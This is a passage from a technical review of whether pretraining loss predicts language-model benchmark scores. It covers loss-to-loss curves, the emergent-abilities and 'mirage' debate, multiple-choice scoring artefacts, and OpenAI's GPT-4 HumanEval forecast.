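The match is not perfect, however. Xia and colleagues generated text by subtracting the probabilities of a 30-billion-parameter model from those of a 125-million-parameter one, to find out what the small model preferred. The text was fluent but odd, continuing "Fortunately, the day wasn't all" with "that great", for example. Every model got better at predicting such text early in training. The smallest model then levelled off, while the larger ones came to find the text less likely. Perplexity on this text followed overall perplexity less closely than perplexity on other kinds of text did, so models with equal overall perplexity don't assign identical probabilities to text. Results on individual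 tasks also fluctuated much more than the average over all 74, and a few tasks improved sharply only after perplexity fell below about 8.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues report a similar pattern in much smaller models. They trained all their models on the same collection of educational web pages and randomly varied the models' size, training settings and network shape. On each of six multiple-choice benchmarks, models with the same loss had similar accuracy. The curve relating loss to accuracy differed greatly between benchmarks, and accuracy did not always rise as loss fell.

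This evidence supports the correspondence, but Lourie and colleagues assumed it and did not set out to prove it, and they recommend checking it on a few tasks in each new project. Their purpose, choosing between network designs, also requires less than forecasting does. If one design needs less compute than another to reach any given loss, it also needs less to reach whatever abilities go with that loss, so a researcher can choose it without knowing what those abilities are. A forecaster has to know how performance on the particular task changes with loss, including at losses no model has reached yet.

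### How training data shift the relation

Loss-to-loss scaling laws describe the relation between a model's loss on one set of text and its loss on another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested a formula of this kind that David Brandfonbrener and colleagues had proposed for models with a single training setup:

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

$L_x$ is the model's loss on a held-out sample of ordinary text, and $L_y$ is its task loss on a benchmark. $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest values of these losses that models trained on a given dataset can reach. The reducible losses, $L_x - E_x$ and $L_y - E_y$, are related by a power law, with constants $K$ and $\kappa$ that researchers fit to the results.

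If this formula holds, it can be combined with the scaling laws for compute. The refitted Chinchilla formula implies that reducible loss falls roughly as $C^{-0.18}$ when developers balance model size and data well. Reducible task loss would then fall as $C^{-0.18\kappa}$. If $\kappa$ were 1, ten times the compute would remove about a third of it. A task loss could therefore be as predictable as the average loss, provided the constants stay the same.

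Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what changes the constants. They compared models that matched in all but one respect:

| What differed between the models | Effect on the loss-to-loss curve |
|---|---|
| Training data | Large |
| Tokenizer | Moderate |
| Architecture (a transformer or Mamba, a quite different design) | Slight |
| Model size, length of text the model can read at once, optimizer settings | Little or none |

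Models trained on educational web pages, on general web text and on the Pile fell on clearly separate curves, so two of these models could have the same loss on the same held-out text but different losses on benchmark answers. But models trained on the Pile and on a version without duplicates, which had much the same mixture of text, shared a curve.

The formula also worked for benchmarks the models could not do. A Mamba model never got above chance on ARC-Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the curve as closely as it did on other benchmarks. So task loss can fall smoothly without being a guide to when accuracy will start to rise. The fit was worse for models with high loss, which were mostly early in training.

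Most of these results concern the average loss over ten or so benchmarks, and the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves had only about 420 million parameters. They found that changing the tokenizer moved the curve, and even a small difference in how two versions of the GPT-2 tokenizer handled special tokens had a visible effect. Lourie and colleagues nonetheless cite the paper as showing that equal loss means equal capability across architectures "and even the tokenizer".

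A developer who improves the training data between the small runs and the large one should therefore expect the large model to deviate from the curve. Developers often make such changes, because better data are one of the main ways to improve a model. Lourie and colleagues accept this limit and recommend their method only for research that keeps the data fixed.

### Measuring loss on text that resembles the task

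A comparison of publicly released models seems at first to contradict all this. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 models from many organisations, with different training data, tokenizers and architectures. The relationship between the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks and their loss on new text was almost linear.

The "compression" in the title is another way to describe loss. A program can use a language model to store text in fewer bits by giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. With the best possible coding, a token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. Dividing the total for a text by its number of characters gives the model's loss in bits per character. Like bits per byte, this measure is comparable across tokenizers.

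The overall correlation between this measure and the average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean a perfect straight-line fit. The typical error was 3.1 percentage points. On HumanEval alone it was 5 points, which is small enough to tell a weak coding model from a strong one but too large to rank two similar models.

Huang and colleagues got these results by choosing text to match the skill they were testing. They used recent web pages for knowledge and common sense, Python code from GitHub for coding, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. When they mismatched the text and the benchmarks, the relation became weaker:

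| Benchmarks | Text used to measure loss | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | −0.935 |
| Knowledge and common sense | Python code | −0.826 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | −0.953 |
| Mathematics | Web pages | −0.623 |
| Word problems solved by writing a program | Python code | −0.731 |
| Word problems solved by writing a program | Mathematics papers | −0.787 |
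| Word problems solved by writing a program | Both together | −0.929 |

A correlation of −0.623 means that loss on web pages accounts for only about 39% of the variation in mathematics scores. Two models can have the same loss on web pages even if one was trained on much more mathematics. Loss on mathematics papers reveals the difference because far more of the tokens in them depend on the relevant skills. In terms of the weighted sum, measuring loss on these papers raises $f_k$ enough for the skill to noticeably affect the average.

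The finding is therefore consistent with data-dependent curves, because Huang and colleagues let the training data vary but measured loss close to the task, where a change in the data affects loss and score together. Their description of the line as a "universal principle" goes too far, though. They included only well-trained models, on the grounds that weaker ones give noisy results, and most developers keep their training data secret, so it is hard to know how different the mixtures were. They also left three of Alibaba's Qwen models, which scored higher than their loss predicted, out of the mathematics fit because those models showed signs of having trained on the benchmark questions. DeepSeek's coding models also scored higher than predicted, possibly because they had trained on text resembling the tests.

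### When models with equal loss still differ

Differences in training data can't account for every exception. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) kept the data fixed and still found models with nearly equal loss but different results on tasks. They used artificial languages, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly, and trained models almost to that minimum. Instead of predicting the next word, their models predicted a hidden word from the words on both sides of it.

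For one language, generated by a random grammar, the tasks were to identify the grammatical category at certain positions in a sentence's structure. Liu and colleagues tested this with a linear probe. They froze the model, took the internal numbers it computes for each sentence (its representations), and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared a normally trained model with one whose training included an extra objective designed to spoil its later performance. They also tested a "lookup table", an imaginary model whose representations are simply the true probabilities:

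| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss and the worst results. A simple classifier did better with a trained model's representations than with the true probabilities, which counts against the idea that natural tasks, in Saunshi and colleagues' sense, explain why language models are useful.

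Liu and colleagues also found that larger models beat smaller ones at the same loss, by 2 to 7 percentage points depending on the language, and that models kept improving on the tasks after their loss had stopped falling. They link these results to flatness, which is how little the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. They prove that, under certain conditions, the usual training algorithm keeps moving towards flatter solutions after reaching the minimum loss. In their experiments, flatter models did better on the tasks.

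Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found a larger gap between loss and usefulness. They trained models of up to 204 million parameters on molecules written as strings of symbols and used them to predict 36 chemical properties. Loss fell steadily as model size, data and compute increased. Larger models usually predicted the properties better, but longer training often made the predictions worse. For 26 of the 36 properties, lower loss during a training run was associated with worse results from a linear probe. Performance peaked before the end of the first of four passes through the data.

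The models' loss also fell on the molecules in the property tests, so unfamiliar molecules were not the cause. But this was loss only on the questions, because the string for a molecule doesn't contain its properties. The pretraining text therefore has no answers for the model to learn to predict, whereas a language model's training text includes many questions followed by their answers. Sagawa and Kojima also tried flatness as a predictor, and it worked no better than loss.

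We can reconcile these exceptions with the OPT results by comparing how the teams scored their models. Xia et al. and Lourie et al. read the answers from the model's own probabilities, so two models that give every token the same probability must give the same answers. Liu et al. and Sagawa and Kojima did further training before scoring, either of a classifier on frozen representations or of the whole network (fine-tuning). The result then depends on how the model represents its input, which can differ between models with the same probabilities. Pretraining loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

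The artificial languages may also exaggerate the problem for current systems. Liu and colleagues saw the clearest differences in models very close to the minimum loss, and they note that getting that close with real text is not yet computationally feasible. Reading answers from the model's probabilities does not remove every exception. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which larger models learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller models with similar perplexity. A prompt full of solved examples may look unlike most of the training text, and models with the same average loss can still differ on unusual text.

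## From the probability of a right answer to a benchmark score

If a developer knows what probability a future model will give to the right answer to each question in a benchmark, they can calculate the model's score by applying the benchmark's marking rule. Marking rules can turn a steady rise in probability into a sudden jump in the score, and sometimes into a drop.

### Answers that must be right in every token

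Some benchmarks count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $n$ tokens of an answer right with probability $p^n$. For a 20-token answer, raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the error rate per token and roughly triples the chance of a perfect answer, from about 0.12 to about 0.36.

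The same arithmetic can make a perfectly smooth scaling law look like a jump. In this example, each tenfold increase in model size halves the loss on the answer's tokens:

| Parameters | Loss per answer token | Probability of each right token | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.8 | 0.449 | 11.0 | 0.00001% |
| 100 million | 0.4 | 0.670 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
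| 1 billion | 0.2 | 0.819 | 3.6 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.1 | 0.905 | 1.9 | 13.5% |
| 100 billion | 0.05 | 0.951 | 1.0 | 36.8% |
| 1 trillion | 0.025 | 0.975 | 0.5 | 60.7% |

On a test of 200 questions, the two smallest models would most likely score zero. An evaluator could easily conclude that the ability first appears at around a billion parameters, although the smaller models were improving all along.

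In practice, tokens are not independent, and many problems have more than one acceptable answer. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that a model can write even the string "123" with several different sequences of tokens. The probability of one reference answer therefore gives only a rough idea of how often a model will be right.

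### Abilities that appeared only in large models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. As scale increases, the score for such an ability stays near the level of random guessing and then rises well above it. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

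Their examples came from several model families and included arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They also counted techniques that help only large models, such as asking for intermediate steps before the final answer. In four of the examples, the gap between the last model at chance and the first one clearly above it was large:

| Benchmark | Model family | Largest model near chance | First model clearly above chance | Increase in training compute |
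|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in Context, whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 times |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14 times |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66 times |

With no models in between, a reader can't tell from a plot whether scores jumped suddenly or rose steadily over a 66-fold increase in compute. The table shows how wrong a forecast from the smaller models could have been. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

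Wei and colleagues did not claim that each ability needs a fixed amount of compute. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, an earlier Google model, scored near chance, even though both were larger and trained with more compute. Better training data may explain PaLM's higher scores, though PaLM also differed from the other two models in other ways.

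They also considered whether the scoring rule caused the jumps. On six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on correct answers fell even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought exact matching could be only part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get right, and on three text-generation tasks under measures that give partial credit. They could not predict where a jump would occur.

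### The case that scoring creates the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) went much further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that most jumps come from researchers' choice of measure. They also argued that small test sets make the problem worse by hiding the low but real success rates of small models. Testing too few large models can also make a curve look abrupt.

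To test this, they had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest model. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is roughly the number of tokens that need to change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as $p^n$ predicts.

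They also looked at published BIG-bench results. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred measures, at most 5 showed signs of emergence. Two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92% of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand, though that percentage depends partly on how many tasks use those measures. As a more direct test, they took tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also produced new "emergent abilities" in image models by choosing a sharp enough measure.

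These experiments show that a jump in accuracy does not by itself show that the model changed abruptly, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) note in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that token edit distance is a strange measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that plotting accuracy on a logarithmic axis makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gradual.

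Berti and colleagues also think the test for emergence in the BIG-bench analysis was too strict. The test divided the range of scores across a model family by the median change from one model to the next, and counted a result as emergent only if the ratio exceeded 100. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 points and a median change of 10, which gives a ratio of only 8.5, even though most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

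Hu and colleagues object that a smoother measure doesn't explain the sudden rise in the score people care about. A program with one wrong token may not run, so users have good reason to care about exact correctness. Even if this objection is right, the mirage argument is encouraging for forecasters. If the probability of each token improves predictably and the marking rule is known, the score should be predictable too, including its sudden rise.

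### Tasks that stay at chance until loss falls far enough

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found jumps in scores that remained when they changed the measure. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. As with the OPT models, models of different sizes scored about the same at the same pretraining loss.

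On eight benchmarks, scores improved from early in training. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of mathematics word problems). Another 28 small models, trained on up to 500 billion tokens, never got clearly above chance on any of the four, so a forecaster with only those models would not have seen the climb.

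All-or-nothing marking can't be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark that is also multiple-choice, rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the difference, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires outside knowledge. They also rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability of the correct option stayed at chance until the same threshold.

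The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement did not reflect knowledge of the answers. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while a model that always gives each letter 25% scores 0.75. Neither model identifies the right answer more often than chance. A model's score can therefore fall from 1.5 to 0.75 just because it stops putting unjustified confidence in one option.

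They apply the same argument to LaMDA. They suspect that the Brier scores in the mirage paper were divided by the number of options, in which case only the largest LaMDA model did better than giving every option equal probability. Wei and colleagues had seen something similar on three multiple-choice tasks, where the losses on right and wrong answers at first fell together as models grew, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. Accuracy rose only when the two losses separated. A lower loss on the right answer is therefore weak evidence of progress on a multiple-choice question unless the right answer also becomes more likely relative to the wrong ones.

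Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by loss instead of size. An emergent ability has a threshold $\eta$, and performance above chance is

$$s(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ rises as the loss $L$ falls. For a fixed amount of training data, the Chinchilla formula becomes $L = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ combines the irreducible loss and the data term. A model then needs at least

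$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

parameters to rise above chance. The size required is very sensitive to the threshold. With the refitted exponent of 0.348, a threshold half as far above $L_\infty$ requires a model about seven times larger. And a forecaster can't find $\eta$ from the scores of models that have not reached it.

The value of 2.2 applies only to this text and tokenizer, and the evidence for it is incomplete. The researchers did not try continuous measures on GSM8K, so exact matching might account for some of the flat stretch there. The shared threshold across four benchmarks is also less remarkable than it seems, because one benchmark is a translation of another and the other two are both collections of exam questions.

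A threshold may also reflect the format of a test as much as its content. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested one model's recall of facts in several formats during training. The model became competent at completing a statement of a fact by step 70,000 and at choosing the fact from a list by step 99,000. It took much longer to learn to check whether a stated fact was true. Someone who used only the multiple-choice test would have concluded that the model learned the facts later than it did.

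### What remains in dispute

Wei and colleagues had already accepted that exact-match scoring can make steady progress look like a jump. The disagreement is over how many jumps remain with better measures and larger tests, and whether those jumps reflect a sudden change in the model.

Some of the apparent suddenness may be luck. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained 200 to 250 models of each size on artificial tasks such as counting, using different random starting points. The results split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The probability of success rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model of each size could see a sharp jump by chance.

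The experiment also covered MMLU questions, using 80 training runs for each setup. The researchers started from two small Qwen models and randomised only their final layers, because training hundreds of models from scratch would have cost too much. The runs still split into groups under a continuous measure of loss, so the marking rule had not caused the split. If large pretraining runs behave the same way, a developer might be able to forecast the chance that a model acquires an ability, but not whether the one model it can afford to train will acquire it.

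Berti and colleagues describe another case in which loss itself changes abruptly. Xinran Gu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, the model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a certain share, it began to learn them, and the transition was visible in its loss on held-out text. A similar transition occurred as model size increased.

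By contrast, Berti and colleagues cite an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two public leaderboards, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. Across 12 benchmarks, scores showed no sharp jumps as model size increased. But the models differed in their training data and post-training, and if each family's scores jump at a different size, pooling the families will hide the jumps.

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that score curves are the wrong evidence for emergence, and that a claim of emergence should identify a new mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers do not yet know which jumps reflect a change of mechanism.

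How to forecast depends on which explanation is right in a given case. If exact matching has hidden steady progress, more careful measurement of small models can reveal it. But if the small models really are at chance, a larger test will only confirm that. A forecaster then needs other evidence, such as how the small models respond to further training on the task, which *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses.

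### From log probability to multiple-choice accuracy

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, which affects models that score well above chance. Schaeffer and colleagues examined it in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They followed the calculation of a score one step at a time and measured how closely each intermediate result was related to training compute.

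The calculation begins with the log probability that the model gives to the correct option as a continuation of the question. Taking the exponential turns this into an ordinary probability. The evaluator then ignores everything the model might have written other than the listed options, and works out the correct option's share of what is left:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p(\text{correct option})}{\sum_i p(\text{option } i)}$$

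Finally, the model gets one point if the correct option has the largest share, and zero otherwise.

The team ran this analysis on five families of openly released models:

| Family | Models | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens, 8 checkpoints each |
| Cerebras-GPT | 7, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters | About 20 tokens per parameter |
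| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion parameters | Up to 3 trillion tokens, 7 checkpoints per size |
| INCITE | 7 billion parameters | 1 trillion tokens |
| LLM360 | Amber, 7 billion parameters | 13 checkpoints |

They used 12 benchmarks: ARC, HellaSwag, MathQA, MC-TACO, MMLU, OpenBookQA, PIQA, RACE, SciQ, Social IQa, WinoGrande and the English part of XWinograd. For each question and each model family, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the result at every step. Their main example uses rank correlation, where a value of 1 means that every increase in compute improved the result on that question.

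On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log probability of the correct option. Converting it to a probability changed nothing, because the models stay in the same order. But when the result was the correct option's share, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Using the Brier score instead made little difference, and using accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks had a similar pattern. Across all combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, the correlations fell in this order at least 82.4% of the time, or 90.4% with the most favourable of three ways to measure correlation.

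The last fall, from share to accuracy, is partly an artefact of the method. Accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1, which limits its correlation with compute. Suppose only a tenth of models get a question right, and all of them used more compute than the rest. The rank correlation would still be only about 0.52. This limit doesn't affect the earlier and larger fall from 90% to 40%, because the correct option's share can take any value between 0 and 1.

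### How a better prediction can lose a point

The correlation falls when the wrong options enter the calculation. We can see why with the earlier question about the Earth's core. Suppose that a small model and a large one give the four options these probabilities:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Iron (correct) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Magma | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Basalt | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Quartz | 0.02 | 0.02 |
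| Anything else | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Correct option's share | 50% | 36% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Points | 1 | 0 |

The large model gives the right answer twice the probability that the small model does, so its task loss is lower, but it still gets the question wrong. It is better at predicting that the answer is a substance found inside the Earth, which raises the probability of "magma" even more than that of "iron". The Brier score gets worse too, so using a continuous measure doesn't solve the problem. If the same thing happens on many questions, larger models will score lower on the whole test, a pattern known as inverse scaling.

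With four options, a share above 50% for the correct option guarantees a point, because no other option can be larger, and a share below 25% guarantees a miss. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, the correct option has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three options split the remaining 0.6 evenly, and wrong if one of them has all of it.

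### What a forecast would need to predict

A forecaster who wants to predict multiple-choice accuracy from probabilities therefore has to predict the probabilities of the correct option and the strongest wrong option on each question, not just their averages. Imagine three questions on which the correct option has a probability of 0.3 and the strongest wrong options average 0.3. If the strongest wrong options have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the model gets two questions right. If they have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, it gets only one right.

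A complete forecast would need a separate scaling curve for every option of every question. MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions with four options each, so the wrong options alone would need 42,126 curves. Schaeffer and colleagues found some reason to think such curves might exist, because the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But among questions where the correct option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. The team did not try to fit the curves, and left open how much doing so would improve a forecast.

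Benchmark scores may be more predictable than these correlations suggest, because the correlations describe single questions, and an average over thousands can follow a much steadier curve. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts among wrong options don't simply cancel out in the average, as the three-question example shows, but they did not measure the size of the resulting error for a whole benchmark. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, average accuracy on MMLU had a correlation of −0.90 with pretraining loss, even though accuracy stayed at chance for a long stretch.

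Coding tests avoid the problem of competing options. If a model writes programs by sampling from its own probabilities, its pass rate is the total probability of all the programs that pass the tests. The pass rate is the same whether the remaining probability is on one wrong program or spread over millions. Guessing almost never produces a working program, so even a tiny pass rate is a sign of ability. Evaluators can measure such small rates by drawing enough samples.

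## GPT-4's coding forecast and its successors

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding performance on HumanEval is the best-known evidence that a developer can use much smaller models to predict a model's ability as well as its loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes this forecast and a separate prediction of loss in a short section.

### The loss forecast

A developer can tune a small model by training it many times, but a run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat. OpenAI therefore developed training methods that behaved predictably at different scales, and tested them by predicting GPT-4's final loss. It fitted this formula to smaller models trained with the same methods:

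$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

$C$ is training compute and $c$ is the irreducible loss. The exponent $b$ is negative, so the loss falls towards $c$ as compute grows. The models in the fit were trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any of the run's partial results.

The test text was a large body of OpenAI's internal code that the company had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was close to the fitted curve, though OpenAI gave no figure for the error. The gap in compute is much larger than in the 300-fold extrapolation by Gadre and colleagues, but the result supports the same step, predicting loss from compute.

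### The coding forecast

OpenAI did not derive its coding forecast from the predicted loss. It fitted a curve directly to the HumanEval pass rates of smaller models, which had at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute:

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\ln(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

$P$ is a set of problems, and $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over them. The constants $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive (this $k$ is unrelated to the number of attempts in pass@k). The left-hand side is the logarithm of the model's pass rate on each problem, averaged over $P$ and negated. It is zero for a model that always solves every problem and higher for weaker models.

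As an invented example, suppose that a model with a millionth of GPT-4's compute scores 6 on this measure, and a model with a thousandth scores 3. A thousandfold increase in compute has halved the measure, so another thousandfold increase should halve it again, to 1.5. Applying $e^{-x}$ turns these values into typical pass rates of 0.2%, 5% and 22%. Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the second model had scored 2.8 instead of 3, the prediction for GPT-4 would have been 1.31, or a typical pass rate of 27%.

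Both forecasts were close, but neither tested whether a particular loss implies a particular pass rate. The coding forecast did not use loss, so its success is evidence about how coding performance relates to compute under one training recipe.

### Which problems the forecast covered

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a single problem that a model never solves makes the average impossible to calculate. OpenAI therefore included only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of samples. Low pass rates are still hard to measure. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, an evaluator who draws 1,000 samples has only a 1% chance of seeing a success.

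Because of this requirement, the formula can predict only how much more reliably GPT-4 will solve problems that small models already solve occasionally. It can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that no smaller model has solved.

The requirement can also distort the fit. Suppose a small model's true pass rate on a problem is 1 in 10,000 and the evaluator draws 1,000 samples. About nine times in ten, no sample will pass and the problem will be excluded. Otherwise, the problem stays in with an estimated pass rate of at least 1 in 1,000, which is at least ten times too high. More samples reduce this bias, but OpenAI did not publish how many it drew.

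HumanEval has 164 problems. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest and divided the rest into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 25 problems. OpenAI plotted results only for the third-easiest group, where it could accurately measure the pass rates of several smaller models. It described the prediction for that group as very accurate and those for the other five as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

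OpenAI did not explain that miss. The sorting may have contributed, because a problem can look easy when the small models do unusually well on it by chance, and that chance result would not carry over to GPT-4. The formula also has no irreducible term, so it predicts that pass rates approach 100% as compute grows. A few badly worded problems or faulty tests would keep any model below 100%, and the effect would be most visible where pass rates are already high.

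OpenAI suggested that the same relation holds for every problem in HumanEval, including the 15 it set aside, but it reported no test on those 15. It also noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale, so the smooth trend applies to the average across problems.

### Why the forecast does not give a benchmark score

People usually report HumanEval results as an average pass rate. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm, which can be the same for models with very different scores:

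| | Pass rate on problem 1 | Pass rate on problem 2 | Average logarithm | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.204 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.204 | 0.3 |

The exponential of the average logarithm is the geometric mean of the pass rates, here 0.3 for both models. The ordinary average is never lower than the geometric mean, so the forecast gives a minimum for the score, but a much weaker maximum. With two problems and a geometric mean of 0.3, the average can be as high as 0.545. With 20 problems, it can be almost exactly 0.95 if the model always solves 19 of them and almost never solves the last.

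GPT-4's published score on HumanEval was 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Predicting GPT-4's score with the formula would also have required information about how pass rates varied within each group and an estimate for the 15 excluded problems, which are worth up to 9 percentage points.

The average logarithm of the pass rate is still sensible to forecast because it reflects early progress on hard problems. Raising a problem's pass rate from 0.1% to 1% changes it as much as raising one from 10% to 100%. An ordinary average would barely change after the first increase, which adds less than one percentage point to the problem's pass rate.

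### What OpenAI registered and what it withheld

OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using only information available before training. This prevented the company from choosing a formula after seeing the result. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI about the timing, because they learned of the predictions from its own report of how accurate they were.

Outside researchers can't repeat the fit either. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method. Its plots set GPT-4's compute to 1 and show every other model's compute as a fraction of that. The company also did not give the values of $\alpha$ and $k$, or the number of problems in each group. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), an entry in an index of developers' transparency, still recorded the size of GPT-4's training data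 as undisclosed.

### Hindsight Neglect and the limits OpenAI acknowledged

The same section of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* also covers Hindsight Neglect, a task on which larger models had done worse. It came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks. The model reads about a bet and has to judge whether taking it was wise, given the odds at the time. In the solved examples, wise bets always win and unwise ones always lose. The final question breaks this pattern, so a model that has learned to judge bets by their outcome gets it wrong.

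Accuracy on this task had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI cited the reversal as an example of how "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". A forecaster extrapolating from the smaller models would have expected GPT-4 to be less accurate than those models. The coding formula couldn't have described this pattern, because with positive constants it allows only improvement. The coding forecast succeeded on a task with a steady trend, but a developer couldn't tell from its fit which other tasks have one.

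OpenAI planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training its next large models, and hoped that other developers would adopt the same goal. It does not appear to have carried out this plan publicly. Its later *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to forecasting risks and studying how dangerous capabilities change with scale. The results were to go into monthly reports for an internal safety group, the company's leaders and its board. A forecast of "high" risk was enough to require tighter security, but outsiders can't check forecasts that are only reported internally.

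OpenAI's later release documents mainly report tests of existing models. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes safety tests during training and on the finished model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announces that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, but doesn't mention any earlier prediction that it would. In June 2026, OpenAI published a forecasting method that replays past conversations with a new model to estimate how it will behave after release, according to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026). This method predicts the behaviour of a model that already exists, rather than a score before training.

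### Sampling until a problem is solved

Since OpenAI kept its method private, other researchers had to test the idea on their own models. Later in 2023, Hu and colleagues published PassUntil, a method for measuring very low pass rates. It samples answers to a problem until a fixed number $r$ pass, then estimates the pass rate as $r/K$, where $K$ is the total number of attempts. If $r$ is 2 and the second success comes on the 400th attempt, the estimate is 0.5%. Easy problems need few attempts, which leaves more computing power for hard ones. Hu and colleagues set $r$ as low as 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts.

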